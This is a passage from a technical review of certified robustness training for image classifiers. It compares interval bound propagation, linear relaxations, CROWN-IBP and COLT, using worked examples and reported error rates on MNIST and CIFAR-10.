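| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5.13% | 14.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% |

Interval training reduces accuracy on unperturbed images by about one percentage point or less on MNIST, but severely on harder data. The relaxation did worse in most of these harder settings, and its error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was above 70% when trained for a perturbation radius of 8/255.

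The sparse first-layer filters mentioned earlier suggest where the accuracy went. They are not peculiar to IBP. Gowal and colleagues found the sparsest filters in networks trained with the relaxation, and Wong and colleagues themselves reported that many of their filters became exactly zero, which leaves much of the network unused. A linear model shows why this happens. If the output is w·x + b, an attacker who can change every input by ε can shift it by

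ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ|

Training against the worst case therefore penalises the sum of absolute weights, and Xiao and colleagues note that this penalty is known to produce sparse weights. IBP contains the same term, because the radius of each first-layer unit is ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

Scores by network size are better evidence of capacity than the filters of one layer, which are a crude measure. At 8/255 the relaxation did worse on the medium network than on the small one, while IBP kept improving with size, so IBP networks could evidently still use some of the extra units. Both methods limit what a network can represent, but IBP could start with a larger network.

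### Does a certificate make a model secure?

These papers present verified error as an answer to the arms race between attacks and defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may amount to "security theater" if users misread what it guarantees.

Their main argument concerns inputs whose true label is unknown. For such an input, a certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same throughout a ball around it, not that the prediction is right or that the input is free of tampering. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate for all of them, and an adversarial example can have one too.

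All of this is correct, but it doesn't change the error rates above, because a test image counts as verified only if the network assigns it the true label. In a deployed network, Wong and Kolter's check for new images still gives some protection, because no misclassified perturbation within ε of a correctly classified image can pass it. A certified adversarial example must come from a larger change or from an image that the network already got wrong. The network misclassifies half of all unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would have many of these to choose from. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius.

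Attackers have no reason to stay inside the certified ball, and many imperceptible changes fall outside it. At ε = 8/255, changing a single pixel by 9/255 is enough to leave the ball. Cullen and colleagues make the general point with different measures of distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which the certificate covers. If the attacker changes just one value, the certificate covers a distance of only 0.03.

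In their 2018 papers, Gowal and colleagues state their results for norm-bounded perturbations only, and Wong and colleagues describe working out which other changes a network should withstand as one of the major challenges. Yet Wong and colleagues also write that provable defences matter "to avoid any possible attack". Read alone, that sentence implies the kind of blanket protection that Cullen and colleagues warn about.

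The critique is less convincing about computation. Cullen and colleagues say that IBP takes so much time and memory that it limits the size of the model. This fits the linear relaxations they discuss alongside IBP, but plain intervals take only about as much computation as two forward passes, and Gowal and colleagues trained a network on downscaled ImageNet images. Loss of accuracy limited interval training much more than hardware did.

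Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that people who trust a certificate may neglect other precautions, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They therefore advise showing certificates only to trusted users. They also call for research on how often certificates lead people to neglect other precautions, which is not yet known.

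## How does CROWN-IBP compute its bounds and mix them?

On CIFAR-10 in 2018, interval training gave the lowest verified error at a radius of 8/255, and Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation gave the lowest at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to combine these advantages. It computes two lower bounds on every margin, one from intervals and one from a linear relaxation, and trains the network on a weighted average of them. In most of their experiments, the weight moves from the linear bound to the interval bound during training.

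### Where each bound falls short

Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training, because ordinary initial weights make the interval widths grow rapidly from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the linear and interval bounds on the margins while training DM-large on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The linear bounds were much tighter at the start of the ramp, but the difference was close to zero by the end because the weights had adapted to intervals. A tighter bound is therefore most useful early in training, when the interval loss provides little useful signal for the optimiser.

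Linear relaxations give tight bounds from the start, but finding the range of every hidden unit with them takes too long on large networks. CROWN-IBP instead takes these ranges from an interval pass and uses the linear relaxation only to bound the margins.

### Two lines for each unstable ReLU

The linear part comes from CROWN, a verifier that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, which also works for curved functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

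α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l),  where s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because α·z is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. Stable units need no approximation.

Wong and Kolter's relaxation sets α = s, which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN chooses α separately for each unit, so as to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

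(α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2

It changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at either α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u is at least |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared this choice with parallel lines on normally trained networks. They looked for the largest radius at which each method could rule out one randomly chosen wrong class. The adaptive slope raised the average radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took about twice as long. The radii were still tiny, at 0.010 and 0.0017.

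In the example network, only h2 is unstable, with an input z between −0.2 and 0.6. Its upper line is 0.75z + 0.15. The adaptive rule sets α = 1 because 0.6 is larger than 0.2, so the lower line is z. The area between the ReLU and this lower line is 0.02, compared with 0.18 for α = 0.

### From the margins back to the input

CROWN-IBP starts with an ordinary interval pass, which gives the bounds l and u for every hidden unit and, with elision, an interval bound on every margin. It then works backwards from the margins, replacing one layer at a time until only the input is left. This second pass runs in the same direction as backpropagation but computes bounds instead of gradients.

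At each stage, c·h + d is a lower bound on the margin, where h is the vector of outputs from one hidden layer, c is a row of coefficients and d is a number. At the last hidden layer, this bound equals the margin, with c = w_y − wⱼ and d = b_y − bⱼ.

To get past the ReLUs, the algorithm replaces every hᵢ with one of its lines. If cᵢ is positive, a low hᵢ makes the margin small, so the lower line is the safe choice. If cᵢ is negative, a high hᵢ makes the margin small, and the upper line is the safe one. These choices fill a diagonal matrix D:

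- Dᵢᵢ = 1 if the unit is always on, and 0 if it is always off.
- Dᵢᵢ = αᵢ if the unit is unstable and cᵢ ≥ 0.
- Dᵢᵢ = sᵢ if the unit is unstable and cᵢ < 0.

The upper lines also add a constant, so the bound becomes c·D·z + d − g, where g is the sum of |cᵢ|·sᵢ·|lᵢ| over the unstable units with negative cᵢ. The layer's input is z = W·h′ + b, where h′ holds the outputs of the layer before. Substituting this gives a bound of the same form one layer further back:

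c′ = c·D·W

d′ = d + c·D·b − g

After the first layer, h′ is the network's input. The margin is then at least c·x′ + d for every x′ in the ball, and the smallest value of this linear function over the ball is

c·x + d − ε·Σᵢ|cᵢ|

The signs of c determine which corner of the box gives the minimum, as in the interval rule for an affine layer, so no solver is needed.

When there are several wrong classes, the algorithm stacks their rows c into a matrix and propagates it backward in one pass. Each row needs its own D because the signs of the coefficients differ from row to row.

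The backward pass takes absolute values only in this last step. As with DiffAI's zonotopes, this lets opposite effects cancel, and all the imprecision comes from unstable ReLUs.

### The bounds on the example network

For the example network the backward pass has a single hidden layer to cross:

| Step | Margin over class 1 | Margin over class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In terms of the hidden units | 2·h2 + 0.1 | h1 − h2 − 0.05 |
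| Line that replaces h2 | z (lower) | 0.75z + 0.15 (upper) |
| In terms of the input | 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.1 | 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.20 |
| Value at (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Largest drop, ε·Σᵢ\|cᵢ\| | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Lower bound | −0.30 | 0.25 |

The linear bound is worse than the interval bound for class 1 and better for class 2:

| Bound | Margin over class 1 | Margin over class 2 |
|---|---|---|
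| Intervals with elision | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Linear | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| Better of the two | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.10 | 0.35 |

At ε = 0.2, neither the linear bound nor the interval bound alone proves the input robust, but taking the better of the two for each margin does. The linear bound alone proves robustness for every ε below 0.125, and the interval bound for every ε below 0.1875. Combining them raises this limit to 0.283, about three quarters of the true limit of 0.375.

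Full CROWN would give the same linear bounds here, because the inputs of the first hidden layer are affine functions of x and their interval ranges are exact. In a deeper network, full CROWN runs a separate backward pass for every hidden unit, which gives narrower ranges, fewer unstable units and closer lines. Jovanović and colleagues measured the difference on an ordinary MNIST network. For each method, they plotted the share of images it could certify at each radius and used the area under the curve as a tightness score. Intervals scored 0.73, CROWN-IBP's linear bound 2.15 and full CROWN 3.36. CROWN-IBP's bound thus kept a little over half of full CROWN's advantage over intervals.

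### Why the linear bound can be looser

The poor bound for class 1 comes from the choice of α. With z as the lower line, h2 can be as low as −0.2, as under DiffAI's zDiag rule. With α = 0, the lower line would be 0 and the linear bounds would be 0.10 and 0.25, enough to prove the input robust without intervals. The area rule gives the wrong line here because it is based on the whole range of z, while the bound on this margin depends only on the line's value at the lowest z.

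This also explains a result that surprised people at the time. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and then verified them with three different bounds. The bounds that are usually tighter gave higher verified errors:

| Dataset and ε | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
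| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced this to the lower lines. They proved that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which every line is flat, with the lower line at ReLU(l) and the upper line at ReLU(u). In the example network, these constants are 0.6 and 1.4 for h1, and 0 and 0.6 for h2. With them, the backward pass returns the interval bounds of 0.10 and −0.05. Setting α = 0 for every unstable unit keeps each lower line at least as high as the flat one, and the sloping upper line is never above the flat one. CROWN-IBP's linear bound is then never looser than the interval bound.

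Lyu and colleagues checked this on a DM-large network trained with IBP for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, its verified error was 70.10% with intervals, 85.66% with the adaptive slope and 70.01% with α = 0. Setting α = 0 therefore removed the adaptive slope's disadvantage, but improved on intervals by only 0.09 percentage points. They attribute the small gain to IBP training switching off many units, since an inactive unit has the same bounds in every method. On an ordinary MNIST network, the kind CROWN's adaptive rule was designed for, more than 95% of units were unstable and the adaptive slope usually gave tighter bounds than α = 0.

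The adaptive slope also makes the training loss jump, as hBox does. Jovanović and colleagues show that the jumps occur when a unit's slope switches between 0 and 1. Suppose h2 in the example has an extra bias w, so its input ranges from w − 0.2 to w + 0.6. As w falls towards −0.2, the linear bound on the margin over class 1 falls to −0.70. Below −0.2, the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part, so α switches to 0 and the bound jumps to 0.10.

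### The mixed objective

CROWN-IBP combines the two bounds on each margin with a weight β between 0 and 1:

m = (1 − β)·m_interval + β·m_linear

The average is a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. If neither part exceeds the true margin M anywhere in the ball, then

m ≤ (1 − β)·M + β·M = M

This holds for every β from 0 to 1, so β can change during training without affecting the guarantee. The full objective has the same form as that of Gowal and colleagues, with the new m in place of the interval bound:

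L = κ·cross-entropy(z) + (1 − κ)·cross-entropy(−m)

The weight κ works as it does in IBP, and β affects only how the worst case is bounded.

For the example network at ε = 0.2, the loss bounds are:

| Bound on the margins | Margins | Bound on the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, β = 0 | 0.10, −0.05 | 1.08 |
| Average, β = 1/2 | −0.10, 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Linear, β = 1 | −0.30, 0.25 | 1.14 |
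| Better of the two for each margin | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.99 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.87. Averaging the two losses instead of the margins would also give a valid bound, but a slightly looser one (1.11 at β = 1/2). Cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so the loss at the averaged margins is never greater than the average of the two losses.

On each margin, the average can't be tighter than the better of the two bounds, but it can prove an input robust when neither bound does by itself. This happens in the example with β = 0.2, where the averaged margins are 0.02 and 0.01, both positive. It works only for β between 1/6 and 1/4, a range nobody could know in advance.

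Lowering β forces the network to learn weights that interval bounds can verify. Using the better bound for each margin would give tighter bounds at every step without extra computation, but the network could then keep relying on the linear bound for some margins throughout training.

### How β changes during training

CROWN-IBP keeps the warm-up and the ramp of IBP. While ε rises over the ramp, β falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. If the weights of the example network stayed fixed and ε_train were 0.2, the margin bounds would change as follows, with class 1 first in each pair:

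| Share of the ramp | ε | β | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Mixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.45 |
| 3/4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.15 | −0.10, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10, −0.05 | −0.30, 0.25 | 0.10, −0.05 |

Up to the halfway point, both hidden units are stable and the linear bounds are exact. Once h2 becomes unstable, the linear bound for class 1 gets worse quickly, but by then it has little weight. The falling β also shrinks the jumps caused by the adaptive slope, since a jump in the linear bound moves the mixed bound by only β times that amount.

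After the ramp, β is 0 and the objective is the same as in IBP. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 passes through the data, with 320 for the warm-up and 1,600 for the ramp. The last 1,280 passes used only interval bounds, so the linear relaxation can affect the final network only through its effect on the earlier weights.

Zhang and colleagues give up the tighter bound because it seems to restrict the network too much at large radii. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 passes through the data, and tracked the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. With the relaxation of Wong and colleagues, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error did not rise much. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an optimiser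 using a linear relaxation tightens its bounds crudely, by shrinking the weights, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one layer of one small network.

Jovanović and colleagues provide better evidence that keeping β at 1 does harm at large radii. They trained networks on CROWN-IBP's linear bound alone and verified them with the same bound. On their convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 24.6%, compared with 13.2% for intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 75.7%, compared with 71.0%. Only the fully connected Fashion-MNIST network did slightly better with the linear bound, at 58.9% compared with 59.6%. They attribute the harm to the bound's jumps and its complicated dependence on the weights, rather than to small weights themselves. The two explanations are compatible, since an optimiser may well shrink all the weights when the loss is difficult to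 minimise.

Zhang and colleagues made one exception to the schedule, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout and also used the linear bound to verify the trained network. They chose this setting because Wong and colleagues had beaten IBP at that radius. They write that they did not tune β or search over its values, but they chose its final value based on which method had already done better on the same benchmark. Anyone using CROWN-IBP on a new problem would therefore have to find out which final value suits it.

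### What the backward pass costs

Let L be the number of affine layers, n the number of inputs and of units in each hidden layer, and n_L the number of classes. An ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix at nearly every layer. Each product takes about n² multiplications, so the whole pass takes O(L·n²), where O leaves out constant factors. The interval pass takes twice as many multiplications, which is still O(L·n²).

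The backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each class. Moving a row back through one layer takes n² multiplications, because D is diagonal and adds almost nothing. For n_L rows and L layers the cost is

O(L·n²·n_L)

This takes about n_L times as much computation as a forward pass, or strictly n_L − 1 times, because the true class has no margin over itself.

Full CROWN must also run a backward pass for every hidden unit. For the n units of layer k, it carries n rows back through k − 1 matrices, which takes (k − 1)·n³ multiplications. Adding this up over all hidden layers gives O(L²·n³), and the margins cost O(L·n²·n_L) as before. The total is

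O(L·n²·(L·n + n_L))

The term L·n comes entirely from the ranges of the hidden units, and it disappears when intervals supply them.

Take a network with 1,000 inputs, six hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, so that L = 7:

| Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 6 million |
| Interval pass | 12 million |
| Backward pass for the margins | 60 million |
| Full CROWN, lower bounds for the hidden units | 15 billion |

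CROWN-IBP needs about 72 million multiplications in all. Full CROWN needs 15 billion for the lower bounds on hidden units and another 15 billion for the upper bounds, because the two use different lines. The margins need only lower bounds.

CROWN-IBP's efficiency advantage over full CROWN is larger in networks with convolutional layers. Full CROWN has to multiply the matrices of two neighbouring convolutions. Graphics cards have no efficient operation for this, so existing programs write the convolutions out as large or sparse matrices. CROWN-IBP starts with the small matrix of the last layer and can pass it back through each convolution with a transposed convolution, which is a standard and fast operation.

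Lyu and colleagues found that verifying one image on an ordinary MNIST network took 0.006 seconds with intervals, 0.011 with CROWN-IBP's linear bound and 0.25 with full CROWN. Full CROWN also used more than 12 gigabytes of memory for one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network, so it could not be used to train a network the size of DM-large.

The backward pass also runs for only part of training. The warm-up doesn't use it, and it isn't needed once β reaches 0, so the slowdown over a whole run is less than a factor of n_L. That factor matters little with ten classes but would be a serious obstacle with a thousand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) removed it by introducing loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly and so needs one row instead of n_L.

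## Did the mixture do better than interval bounds alone, and why?

CROWN-IBP beat IBP in nearly every test that Zhang and colleagues ran. For their main comparison, they used Gowal and colleagues' code base to train DM-large with both methods. They tried three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss: keeping it at 0, lowering it from 1 to 0.5, and lowering it from 1 to 0. This gave 15 pairs of networks, and 21 comparisons because they tested some MNIST networks at several radii. CROWN-IBP had lower verified error and lower PGD error in all 21.

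### Scores on the largest network

For each radius, the table lists the κ schedule that gave CROWN-IBP its lowest verified error, and the IBP network trained with that schedule.

| Dataset and ε_test | κ | Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1 to 0 | IBP | 1.14% | 2.11% | 2.81% |
| | | CROWN-IBP | 1.17% | 1.81% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 to 0.5 | IBP | 2.12% | 6.78% | 8.47% |
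| | | CROWN-IBP | 1.82% | 6.05% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1 to 0 | IBP | 2.74% | 11.14% | 14.80% |
| | | CROWN-IBP | 2.17% | 9.47% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0 | IBP | 38.54% | 49.72% | 55.21% |
| | | CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 40.28% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | IBP | 59.41% | 68.96% | 71.22% |
| | | CROWN-IBP | 54.02% | 65.42% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 to 0 | IBP | 68.88% | 76.95% | 78.91% |
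| | | CROWN-IBP | 66.06% | 75.23% | 76.80% |

Choosing κ this way slightly favours CROWN-IBP. IBP did better with other schedules at 8/255 (70.81%) and 16/255 (78.12%), but still did worse than CROWN-IBP. Gowal and colleagues had also published a lower interval-verified error for IBP at 8/255 (68.44%), using a different training recipe.

A lower verified error can mean that a network is more robust, or only that it is easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, the CROWN-IBP network was more robust than the IBP network. At 2/255, PGD caused errors on 49.72% of images for the IBP network, so its true error is at least that high, while the CROWN-IBP network's true error is at most its verified error of 46.03%. At 8/255, the corresponding bounds are 68.96% and 66.94%. On MNIST at 0.3, the true error is between 6.78% and 8.47% for the IBP network and between 6.05% and 7.02% for the CROWN-IBP network. These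 ranges overlap slightly, so either network could be the more robust one.

The gain was largest at 2/255, where β stayed at 1, so the loss used only the linear bound on the margins and the gain did not come from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues note that this was the first IBP-based method to beat Wong and colleagues at this radius. CROWN-IBP's lead over Wong and colleagues in verified error is eight images out of 10,000, though its standard error is also about three points lower. On the medium network, CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 49.57%, compared with Wong and colleagues' published 46.59%. The full relaxation was therefore still ahead at equal size, and CROWN-IBP caught up because it needed little enough computation to train a larger network.

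The benefit depends on network size, but not in a consistent direction. With κ = 0, CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error by the following amounts:

| Setting | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 8.19 points | 3.76 points | 3.45 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.36 points | 2.98 points | 4.28 points |

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that CROWN-IBP consistently outperforms IBP for any of the three networks and any κ schedule. On the small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, CROWN-IBP did worse than IBP with the other two schedules, by 0.47 and 0.22 points.

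Nobody had published a verified error for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 before. The best network at that perturbation size is verified on 23% of test images, whereas one that gave every image the same label would be verified on 10%. It also misclassifies two thirds of unperturbed images, so the result is of little practical use.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

To compare the methods over a range of trade-offs, Zhang and colleagues trained DM-large for 8/255 with three final values of κ (0.5, 0.25 and 0) and eleven starting values for each. Networks with lower verified errors tended to have higher standard errors, but CROWN-IBP's networks had better combinations of the two. At a verified error of 70%, CROWN-IBP's standard error was about 45%, compared with about 55% for IBP, a difference of about a thousand correct answers on the unperturbed test set.

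The final value of κ mattered much more than the starting value. When κ ended at 0.5 instead of staying at 0, CROWN-IBP's standard error fell from 54.02% to 45.47%, while its verified error rose only from 66.94% to 69.55%. Many users would prefer the network trained with the higher final κ. Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe first choice, and ending at a higher value if standard accuracy matters more.

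### Stability across networks and schedules

A result on one carefully tuned network says little about how a method behaves on others. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 18 smaller architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, and reported the best, median and worst verified error in each group. These are some of the results with κ = 0:

| Group | IBP: best, median, worst | CROWN-IBP: best, median, worst |
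|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, 10 small networks | 10.54%, 12.02%, 20.47% | 8.87%, 11.29%, 16.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3, 8 medium networks | 10.43%, 10.83%, 11.99% | 7.46%, 8.47%, 8.57% |
| MNIST, 0.4, 10 small networks | 16.72%, 18.89%, 37.42% | 15.38%, 18.57%, 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, 8 medium networks | 55.47%, 56.41%, 58.54% | 49.57%, 50.83%, 52.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 8 medium networks | 72.75%, 73.23%, 73.82% | 70.79%, 71.61%, 72.29% |

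On small MNIST networks at 0.4, CROWN-IBP and IBP have almost equal medians, and CROWN-IBP's main advantage is that its worst network is much better than IBP's. On medium CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, CROWN-IBP is better throughout, but its results vary slightly more than IBP's.

IBP failed on one medium CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 when κ fell from 1 to 0.5. The verified error was 97.93%, although the standard error was an unremarkable 54.12%. The network had learned to classify images but not to keep its intervals narrow. CROWN-IBP's worst verified error in the same group was 76.66%.

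Zhang and colleagues also varied the ramp from 10 to 60 passes through the data on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. With short ramps and κ = 0, IBP did not converge reliably on all the networks. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every ramp length. On MNIST at small radii, a shorter ramp lowered the verified error because it acted as early stopping and limited overfitting.

Finally, they used CROWN-IBP to train ten small MNIST networks five times at each of four radii. The standard deviation of the verified error was at most 0.3 points in 37 of the 40 cases, and 0.9 points in the worst case. They did not report matching runs for IBP, so although these figures show that CROWN-IBP is repeatable, we can't tell whether it is more repeatable than IBP.

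### What the tighter bound cost

CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. In the table below, the DM-large times are for four graphics cards and the other times are for one. "Relaxation" is Wong and colleagues' method with 50 random projections.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest MNIST network | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
| A medium MNIST network | 17 minutes | 61 minutes | 45 hours |
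| A medium CIFAR-10 network | 23 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 hours |
| DM-large, MNIST | 63 minutes | 93 minutes | – |
| DM-large, CIFAR-10 | 11 hours | 25 hours | – |

The MNIST results suggest that IBP would not have caught up if it had been trained for as long as CROWN-IBP. For ε_train = 0.4, Zhang and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP for 200 passes through the data and IBP for the original 100. IBP got one or two points worse when trained for 200 passes. CROWN-IBP still reached 7.01% at ε_test = 0.3 when trained for only 100, so the extra passes do not explain its lead there.

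### Better bounds at the start of training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improved stability to the tighter bounds at the start of training, which keep the loss in a reasonable range while the network learns weights that suit interval bounds.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* gives an idea of how loose the initial bounds are. For a linear network with one hidden layer of d units and random normal weights, the average width of the true output range divided by the average width from intervals is

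√π·Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500 it is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because the true range and the intervals shrink together. A backward linear pass would be exact on this network, since it has no ReLUs.

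The gap between the linear and interval bounds closed during CROWN-IBP training, but this is only weak evidence for this account. The falling β forces the network to rely on intervals, so the gap would probably have closed even if the early linear bounds had not helped. IBP's failures with short ramps are better evidence, because a bad start should do the most harm when the ramp is short. Shi and colleagues' success with better initial weights also suggests that the start matters, and it means that a linear relaxation is not the only remedy.

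### Networks that fit only one verifier

By the end of training, an IBP network suits intervals so well that other verifiers do worse on it than intervals do, as the previous section's verified errors show. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap grew with the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the verified error was 7.37% with intervals, 24.17% with CROWN and 45.37% with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. At ε = 0.4, they were 16.76%, 99.57% and 99.98%.

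The example network behaves in the same way once the weight on x2 in h2 is negative enough for intervals with elision to prove the input robust at ε = 0.2. The table gives the lower bound on the margin over class 1 for two such weights:

| Weight on x2 | Input range of h2 | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | [−0.44, 0.52] | 0.10 | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| −1.6 | [−0.56, 0.48] | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.42 |

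All three methods give a positive bound for class 2, so the result depends on the bound for class 1. Interval bounds verify both versions of the network, CROWN verifies one, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation verifies neither.

The difference again comes from the lower lines. Wong and Kolter's line falls below zero for every unstable unit, but CROWN's adaptive line stays at zero when the weight is −1.6, so CROWN loses nothing on this margin. This may also explain why CROWN did better than Wong and Kolter's relaxation on the IBP-trained networks, if many of the unstable units in those networks have mostly negative ranges.

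So when a verifier that is usually tighter gives a high verified error for an IBP network, this is weak evidence that the network lacks robustness. For the same reason, CROWN-IBP must verify its networks with intervals after lowering β to 0.

### Too much restraint from linear relaxations

Zhang and colleagues say it helps to drop the linear bound later because the relaxation over-regularises the network, restraining the weights so much that the network can no longer fit the data. Better early bounds can't explain this benefit.

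Besides the shrinking weights described earlier, they found indirect evidence at small radii, where some regularization is useful. They trained two medium MNIST networks with CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1. One clearly overfit, with a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. Adding a small penalty on the sum of absolute weights raised its training error to 0.98% and lowered its test error to 3.60%, close to the 3.67% that Wong and colleagues had achieved. The penalty also lowered the other network's test error from 6.02% to 4.02%. At ε = 0.2, the penalty lowered the networks' test errors by only 0.58 and 0.92 points.

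Interval training thus constrains some networks too little at small radii, and an explicit penalty can replace the constraint that a linear relaxation seems to provide. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the same constraint causes the poor results at large radii.

### Interval training as ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that intervals work well because the interval calculation is an ordinary ReLU network. It has the same depth as the original network and takes two images as input, one with every pixel lowered by ε and the other with every pixel raised by ε.

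For the example network, let l1 and l2 be the lower ends of the inputs, 0.4 and 0.2, and u1 and u2 the upper ends, 0.8 and 0.6. The larger network then computes:

lower end of h1 = ReLU(l1 + l2) = 0.6

lower end of h2 = ReLU(l1 − u2) = 0

upper end of h2 = ReLU(u1 − l2) = 0.6

bound for class 1 = 2·(lower end of h2) + 0.1 = 0.10

bound for class 2 = (lower end of h1) − (upper end of h2) − 0.05 = −0.05

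The larger network uses the original network's weights, except that a negative weight connects a lower end to an upper end. If it gives the true class a score of 0 and every other class the negative of its margin bound, it classifies an image correctly exactly when intervals verify the original network on that image. In the example, it wrongly predicts class 2, which scores 0.05. The larger network's standard error is therefore the original network's verified error, and minimising the larger network's ordinary cross-entropy is the same as minimising the worst-case loss of IBP.

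Gradient descent trains ordinary ReLU networks well, so it may also work well on the network that computes interval bounds. A linear relaxation can also be written as a network, but a more complicated one that sometimes has to sort units into on, off and unstable, and this sorting is not differentiable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leads the optimiser to shrink the weights, which would link the conjecture to over-regularisation.

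The larger network may be easy to train from suitable weights but hard to train from ordinary initial weights. In that case, the conjecture is compatible with the idea that IBP has trouble getting started, even though the two seem to conflict.

### Later tests of these explanations

Later work supports the conjecture about simplicity better than the one about over-regularisation. Jovanović and colleagues calculated how bounds change when the first-layer weights move along a straight line. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the distance moved, whereas CROWN-IBP's linear bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree could reach about 200 million in a network with five affine layers of 100 units. They also tested jumps in the loss separately, by loosening the intervals on an MNIST network with and without jumps. With moderate loosening, the verified error was 20.0% without jumps, 18.2% with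 a few and 43.0% with very many, even though both versions with jumps had tighter bounds. The extra tightness therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* finds that training with intervals also regularises heavily. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP gave a tightness of 0.977 and a standard error of 57.8%, compared with 0.007 and 30.7% for PGD training. Strong regularisation is therefore not specific to linear relaxations, and their poor results at large radii are probably due more to a loss that is hard to minimise.

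### A rival that attacked the relaxation

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, took a different approach to the same problem. Their method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it uses a convex relaxation to enclose the values that the layer can produce, runs an attack to search this set for a point that makes verification fail, and trains the later layers on that point.

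In the example network, suppose COLT's attack searches the box of hidden values, with h1 between 0.6 and 1.4 and h2 between 0 and 0.6. The loss is highest at (0.6, 0), where it is 0.91. No input reaches this point, so the attack overestimates the true worst-case loss of 0.87. The interval loss is even higher, at 1.08, because it combines the worst value of each margin even though they occur at different points. COLT's loss can therefore be closer to the true worst case, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound during training, since an attack may miss the worst point.

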